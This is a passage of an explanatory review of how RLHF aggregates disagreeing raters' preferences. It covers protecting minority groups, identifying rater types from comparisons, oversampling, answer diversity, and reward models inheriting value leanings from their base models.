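The two effects are of similar size, and each is about half as large when the other change has already been made. The better rule with a 1% minority served that minority slightly better than the weaker rule with a 20% minority. The results were less consistent on a second task, which used school mathematics problems. SharedRep-RLHF gave the minority a higher average score in only three of five settings, although with a 5% minority it more than doubled the score, to 0.288.

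Both rules are designed to protect small groups, so the comparison shows how much one improves on the other, but it omits the ordinary rule that critics of aggregation blame. The minority's share also stops at 20%, and the groups' preferences came from a controlled set-up in which the researchers knew the true reward. Real raters would give noisier judgments, and a developer would first have to identify who belonged to the minority.

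## Can a better aggregation rule make up for missing raters?

An aggregation rule can protect a small group only if the raters include people who share its preferences. Suppose a developer recruits none of the 30% of people who like caveats, so everyone in the pool prefers the direct answer. Majority rule and the alternatives then all produce the direct answer. A proportional rule copies a 100/0 split, the worst-off rule applies to only one group, and training a separate model for each group produces a single model. The cautious answer could survive only because training pulls the model towards the reference model, which happens whether or not anyone wants that answer.

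A small group can be missing from the rater pool by chance. A random pool of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Even if two or three members take part, applying a rule that protects groups still requires identifying them and working out what they want.

### How small a group can be

MaxMin-RLHF tunes the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated MaxMin-RLHF's film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to do roughly as well as the majority.

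MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone. The bound on the fitting error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about 4.5 times as large for a group with 1% of the data as for one with 20%. Because the bound depends on the number of comparisons, 20% is not a universal minimum share. A group that supplies 1% of a million comparisons has 10,000, five times as many as a group that supplies 20% of 10,000.

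The rule also needs enough comparisons to tell which group is worst off. In the researchers' proof, the number that guarantees this depends on how much the groups differ in the variety of their ideal answers. Halving that difference multiplies the number by at least 16.

Their remedy assumes that groups have some tastes in common. The score that group u gives an answer is

(features of the answer) × B × w_u

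where B describes a few traits, such as brevity, and w_u is the weight that group u puts on each trait. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B, so a small group's own comparisons mainly have to determine its weights. The film-review experiment used two traits, whereas MaxMin-RLHF fits a weight for each of GPT-2's 768 features separately for every group.

The researchers' error bound for this method depends only on the total number of comparisons from all groups. That can't be right for very small groups, because the bound would guarantee accurate weights even for a group that supplied no comparisons. Sharing reduces the number of comparisons each group has to supply, but every group still has to supply some.

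In the film-review experiment, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. Sharing raised a 1% minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69. A policy tuned on the groups' true rewards gave the minority an average score of 0.81, so sharing closed a little under half of the gap. The majority's score also rose, from 0.45 to 0.69.

The groups had less in common in the mathematics experiment. The majority's score put 80% of its weight on brevity, the minority's put 80% on step-by-step explanation, and both put the rest on correctness. Sharing helped the minority when it supplied 10% of the data or less. At 15% and 20%, separate reward models gave it slightly higher scores (0.317 against 0.277, and 0.296 against 0.270). These results are noisy, since MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority a higher score at 1% than at 5% or 10%. But it makes sense that borrowing from other groups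 helps most when a group has little data of its own, and can hurt once it has enough.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

In these experiments, the researchers knew which group each rater belonged to. A developer with one-off comparisons from unidentified raters may be unable to tell which groups exist, however many comparisons there are. For example, these three populations produce identical data:

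| Population | How people rank the answers | Split on every pair | Answer that nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half: direct, compromise, cautious. Half: cautious, compromise, direct | 50/50 | Compromise |
| B | Half: compromise, direct, cautious. Half: cautious, direct, compromise | 50/50 | Direct |
| C | Nobody has a preference, so everyone picks at random | 50/50 | All of them |

A rule that protects the worst-off group should choose the compromise in population A and the direct answer in population B. In population C, any answer would be acceptable. No rule can choose correctly for all three populations, because they produce the same percentages.

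If each rater ranked all three answers, the developer could tell the populations apart. Two different comparisons from the same person would also be enough. In population A, everyone who prefers the direct answer to the compromise also prefers the compromise to the cautious answer, whereas in population B they all prefer the cautious answer to the compromise.

Showing people the same pair twice is less informative, because it would reveal the random choices in population C but not distinguish A from B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that the disagreement due to lasting differences between people equals how often two different raters disagree about a pair minus how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice.

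Rankings of three answers are not always necessary to handle hidden differences between raters. Linked comparisons from one person can also work, and in some cases anonymous comparisons are enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such rankings are necessary, and Raheja and Pochhi repeat this in their survey as a general result.

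Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that anonymous comparisons can reveal a mixture of exactly two types of rater if each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five answers, except for rare coincidences in the scores. With n answers, the unknowns are n − 1 score gaps for each type and the share of raters who belong to the first type, or 2n − 1 in total. The data supply one percentage per pair of answers, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Four answers give too few percentages, 6 for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

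Chatbot raters usually see only two answers to a question. Their choices give one percentage, which isn't enough to determine three unknowns, and there are surely more than two types of rater. A reward model that learns patterns across many questions has more information to use, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Rankings can also fail to reveal the types of rater in a pool if they cover too few answers. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), full rankings of six answers can reveal two types, and full rankings of ten can reveal up to 24, apart from rare coincidences. With only three answers, two different mixtures of types can produce the same rankings under the standard statistical model.

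### What a little information about raters buys

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask how much a developer needs to know about raters to tune one model for a mixed population. They aim for the highest average score across types of rater. They prove that only a weighted sum of the types' scores keeps the same ranking of answers when a constant is added to all of one type's scores. This rules out ranking answers by the score of the worst-off type.

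They also extend Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that the average score can't be recovered from comparisons to raters who choose with some randomness. Suppose half of raters choose an answer 97% of the time and the other half choose it 37% of the time. The developer sees the answer chosen 67% of the time, just as if every rater chose it at that rate. But the average score gap is 1.47 in the mixed population and 0.71 in the uniform one. At β = 1 with a neutral reference model, the best policy would give the answer 81% of the time for the mixed population and 67% for the uniform one.

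The error arises because DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. In the mixed population, someone with the average score gap of 1.47 would choose the answer 81% of the time, but the population as a whole chooses it 67% of the time. Shirali and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on how much the score gap varies between people. In this example, the correction lowers the prediction to 62%, which reduces the error from 14 points to 5.

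The correction needs two comparisons from each person. A second model uses these to learn how likely the same person is to make any two given choices, and the variation between people can be calculated from those probabilities. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's age, politics or group. In a simulation with three equally common types of people, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favoured answers on either side, which had higher average scores.

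More information makes it possible to recover the average exactly, but the method has a new drawback. Suppose one rater of each type judges every pair. The odds that they all choose one answer rather than all choosing the other are the product of each type's odds. In the mixed population, these are 0.97/0.03 and 0.37/0.63, which multiply to about 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, twice the average gap of 1.47. Unanimous pairs therefore give the average gap exactly, and DPO can train on them after rescaling.

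Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that tunes the policy directly, without a reward model, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to reach the right policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry raters. If each of ten types independently chose the direct answer 70% of the time, they would all agree on fewer than 3% of pairs. Most of the data would go unused, especially on the questions that divide people.

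The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Models trained with the method agreed with the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous data. For reward models, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers sampled judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test didn't measure how much data the method would discard.

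One proposal for using all the data is to train a reward model for each type of rater, average the scores and relabel the comparisons with the result. This again requires enough raters of each type. It also wouldn't necessarily help a minority, because the majority's answer can still have the highest average score.

### Oversampling instead of a new rule

A developer can also get some of the effect of a new rule by changing the raters. If the people who like caveats supply half of the judgments instead of 30%, a neutral reference model ends up giving each answer half of the time at any β. The worst-off rule gave the same result when both groups had equally strong preferences. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, more of the smaller group's gain came from an even mix of raters than from the new rule.

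Any target other than an even split is hard to hit when β is small. Suppose a developer wants the cautious answer to appear 30% of the time at β = 0.1, which requires it to win 48% of judgments. If the developer measures the split from 1,000 judgments, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the cautious answer could make up anywhere from 11% to 60% of the output.

Oversampling also stops working when many minorities need it. Suppose a population consists of several groups of equal size, and each disagrees with everyone else on one topic of its own. If the developer treats the groups alike, each can supply at most an equal share of the judgments.

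| Number of groups | Share of judgments each supplies | How often each group's answer appears on its topic, β = 0.1 | The same, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.002% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | under 0.001% | 10% |

At β = 0.1, a 10% minority needs a 44.5% share to be protected, so protecting all ten groups would take an impossible 445%. Raising β to 1 protects all ten without oversampling, but it lowers quality, as Slocum and colleagues found.

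A developer could instead recruit separately for each topic, so that a group supplies nearly half of the judgments only where it disagrees with everyone else. The developer would need to know in advance who disagrees about what. The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that a single network can't keep the odds on one topic fully separate from those on another. Without separate recruitment, the group would gain influence on every topic, so people recruited for their views on end-of-life care would also supply nearly half of the judgments on how long an email should be.

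Weighting existing raters also adds statistical noise. If 100 of 1,000 raters belong to a minority and the developer weights their judgments to count for 44.5% of the total, the result is about as noisy as one from 430 equally weighted raters.

The extra influence also raises a question of fairness. Shirali and colleagues say that counting people unequally needs a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

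Oversampling is more useful as a way to learn what a small group wants. Polling organisations often interview extra members of a small group to measure its views accurately, then weight their answers down to the group's true share of the population. A developer can do the same with raters and use the aggregation rule to set how much influence each group has. The worst-off rule doesn't depend on group size, so under it the developer can skip the weighting, and the extra raters only make the group's reward model more accurate.

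### What to do first

A developer should start by recording an anonymous code for the rater with each judgment, which is enough to link a rater's choices. PRISM also records demographic details. Each rater should judge several pairs, see some of them twice, and occasionally rank three or more answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares such decisions to the design of a ballot. Response times may be worth keeping too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses them as a sign of how strongly a rater prefers an answer, and reports better predictions for people whose preferences were not in the training data.

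The next step is to recruit enough people from each group. One judgment each from about 400 people is enough to estimate a group's split on one question to within 5 percentage points. A developer recruiting at random would need about 4,000 people to get 400 from a group that makes up 10% of the population. The groups that matter may not be demographic, so it makes sense to start with a broad pool, look for raters who make similar choices, and then recruit more people like those in the small clusters.

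A developer can choose the rule last because it is the easiest part to change. With linked judgments from every group, the developer can compare a proportional rule, the worst-off rule and separate models on the same data. With anonymous comparisons, the developer could still raise β but would have to go back to raters before trying most of the rules that protect groups. Choosing the rule last doesn't mean that it matters less than the raters, because a small β can remove a minority's answer even when the data on every group are good.

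## Could the cause be the starting model or the answers on offer?

Recruiting different raters and changing the aggregation rule both rely on raters' judgments to determine a tuned model's output. But raters can choose only among the answers developers show them, and the model already has leanings before tuning begins. If all the answers reflect the same values, or if the model's original leanings survive tuning, neither remedy can achieve much.

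### Models vary less than people do

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers. One was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, with one at each extreme and one in between.

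Most prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity.

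In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle of both dimensions. Most of the variation was within countries, so recruiting by nationality would capture little of it. The researchers had each model answer the prompts 20 times, and GPT-4o judged where the answers fell on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model answers.

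The study probably exaggerates the contrast between varied people and uniform models. Its main analysis leaves out all cases where someone preferred Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves about three choices per American on each dimension, so people's scores would vary widely even if everyone chose at random. A model's score is averaged over about 20 prompts, which removes much of the randomness. But randomness can't explain why the models lean the same way. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may lean differently.

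The answer sets provide more direct evidence. Raters usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average across models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

### What raters cannot express

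If a model gives a cautious answer 4% of the time and a direct one otherwise, a set of four independent answers will include at least one cautious answer 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%, of the time. In the other 85% of sets, raters who like caveats have to choose among four direct answers, so they pick by length or tone, or at random. Their choices contain no information about caution, even if everyone in the pool likes caveats. Majority labels, a worst-off-group rule and a separate reward model for each group would all fail to recover this preference from those sets, because they can use only the choices raters made.

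Zhang and colleagues tested how much the answers matter by tuning models on three versions of PRISM. All three used the opening messages that PRISM's participants had written, but the answers came from different places:

- Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote four answers independently.
- The 21 models in the original PRISM study.
- Llama 3.3 70B again, this time writing four answers together after an instruction to "represent diverse values".

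They call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in a set makes similar ones less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

GPT-4o then acted as the rater, always choosing the answer that best expressed a given value. After tuning, GPT-4o judged whether the tuned model expressed that value more strongly than the original. The table shows how often the tuned model won, using Llama 3.1 8B and DPO with β = 0.05. A result of 50% means tuning made no difference.

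| Value the rater favoured | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Every judgment in the experiment comes from a judge who favours the preference being taught, so the raters are as favourable as possible and there is almost no disagreement to combine. Even so, the model learned hardly any traditional or survival values from the ordinary answers. Varied answers from one model worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

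GPT-4o chose the answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows whether a dataset can convey a preference, not whether people would like the tuned models. It also covers only two dimensions of value. Varied answers did worse than PRISM's at conveying survival values (43% against 49%) when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training the smaller model. In some GRPO runs, the researchers used a smaller β for the varied answers, so harder optimisation may account for part of the gain. The DPO results in the table do not have this problem.

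Sana et al. and Oh et al. used PRISM when they changed only the raters. They found modest effects, perhaps partly because PRISM's answers are similar to each other. The same raters might have changed a model more if they had seen more varied answers.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Raters first saw three varied answers and one ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, then four varied answers at each later turn. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

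The dataset also has much of the information needed to study disagreement. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

The rater pool is less satisfactory. The researchers wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian raters were men, and people over 55 struggled with the rating software. All raters needed some English, which may have kept out people with less education. In response, the researchers recruited a second wave and published subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. The answers also all come from one model, Llama, so they include only the values it expresses when asked for variety.

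### Whose opinions do reward models reward?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven publicly available reward models. Each model scored every answer to a set of survey questions. Elle converted the scores to percentages proportional to e^score and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each answer. These people were respondents in PRISM and in Pew Research Center surveys covering 60 demographic groups.

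Agreement ranges from 0 to 1. On the measure for ordered answers, a reward model that splits 70/30 has an agreement of 0.8 with a group that splits 50/50. Agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The choice of reward model affected agreement more than the choice of demographic group did.

The groups still ranked in a similar order across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models' scores most closely matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The choice of model therefore mainly predicts how closely the scores match people in general, rather than which groups they match best.

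The scale of models' scores may also explain part of the difference between them. Doubling every score would turn a 70/30 split into 84/16 and lower agreement with an evenly divided group from 0.80 to 0.66, without changing which answer the model scores highest. A model that had no preference and gave every answer the same score would agree perfectly with that group.

Elle compared existing reward models from different developers, without training any. The models differ in starting model, size and preference data, including who supplied the judgments, so the study can't show which of these caused the differences in their results.

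### Same judgments, different starting models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the starting model by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. Each reward model then scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

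The Llama reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "success", while the Gemma ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models already had the same leanings before reward training. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

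The trained models were small and the answers were single words, so the size of the effect in a full conversation is uncertain. But a small group usually supplies far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, and the citizens' panel that Sana and colleagues used supplied 5,737. A separate reward model for such a group might therefore mostly repeat the starting model's leanings, which would weaken any aggregation rule that relies on separate reward models. The starting model can influence the result again during policy tuning, because tuning pulls the policy towards the reference model.

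By the time preference tuning begins, a model has usually also learned to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this changed the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. Imitating real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. When the model imitated synthetic examples instead, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

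Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning rarely changes these positions, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. On three topics, DPO moved the share of supportive, neutral or opposing answers by at most 13 points. But SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, so "rarely" may be too strong. When the researchers built comparisons whose answers differed in values, preference tuning changed the models' positions, and the outcome depended on the algorithm.

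### Do models represent countries more equally after tuning?

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries would. They measured accuracy by how closely the predicted answers matched the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. To measure inequality, they divided the standard deviation of accuracy across countries by the average accuracy.

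They tuned five models with DPO and GRPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Neither method systematically improved accuracy or equality. The table shows results with human labels for the three models whose untuned scores are available. Each cell gives accuracy, then inequality.

| Model | Before tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.627, 3.6% | 0.579, 4.1% | 0.533, 5.2% |
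| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.538, 5.3% | 0.512, 6.8% | 0.511, 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.539, 4.5% | 0.514, 6.4% | 0.529, 4.8% |

They also repeated the tuning with labels from a GPT model instead of the human labels, which changed accuracy by at most 0.031 for any combination of model and method. By contrast, after DPO on the same human labels, accuracy ranged from 0.512 to 0.828 depending on the starting model.

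This is weak evidence that raters don't matter. The comparisons were about helpfulness and harmlessness, not national values, and the researchers did not vary who supplied the human labels or how training combined them. Also, a model that can imitate a country's people when asked may not express their values by default.

### What remains of the dispute

The choice of raters and the aggregation rule can both matter once the answers differ. In the PRISM experiment with varied answers, the method and β stayed the same, and the model moved towards whichever value the judge favoured. That supports the claim that changing the raters can change the model.

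But varied answers alone don't protect a minority, and under the usual rule they can make its preferred answer rarer. Suppose again that the starting model gives the cautious answer 4% of the time. If no comparison includes a cautious answer, tuning should change that figure little. If the developer adds cautious answers and a representative pool prefers the direct one by 70 to 30, tuning at β = 0.1 cuts the cautious answer to about one in 115,000 responses.

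The pull towards the starting model also limits the remedies. With β raised to 1, the cautious answer would still be at only 1.8%, and people who like caveats would have to supply 91% of the judgments to bring it to 30%. Preference-matching RLHF avoids that pull, but its reward model would first have to learn the 70/30 split, which requires raters to compare cautious answers with direct ones.

An experiment that compares rater pools and aggregation rules should therefore check that the answers on offer include what each group prefers. Otherwise, changing either the raters or the rule could appear to have little effect. The experiment should also repeat the comparison with more than one starting model, in case the result depends on one model's leanings.
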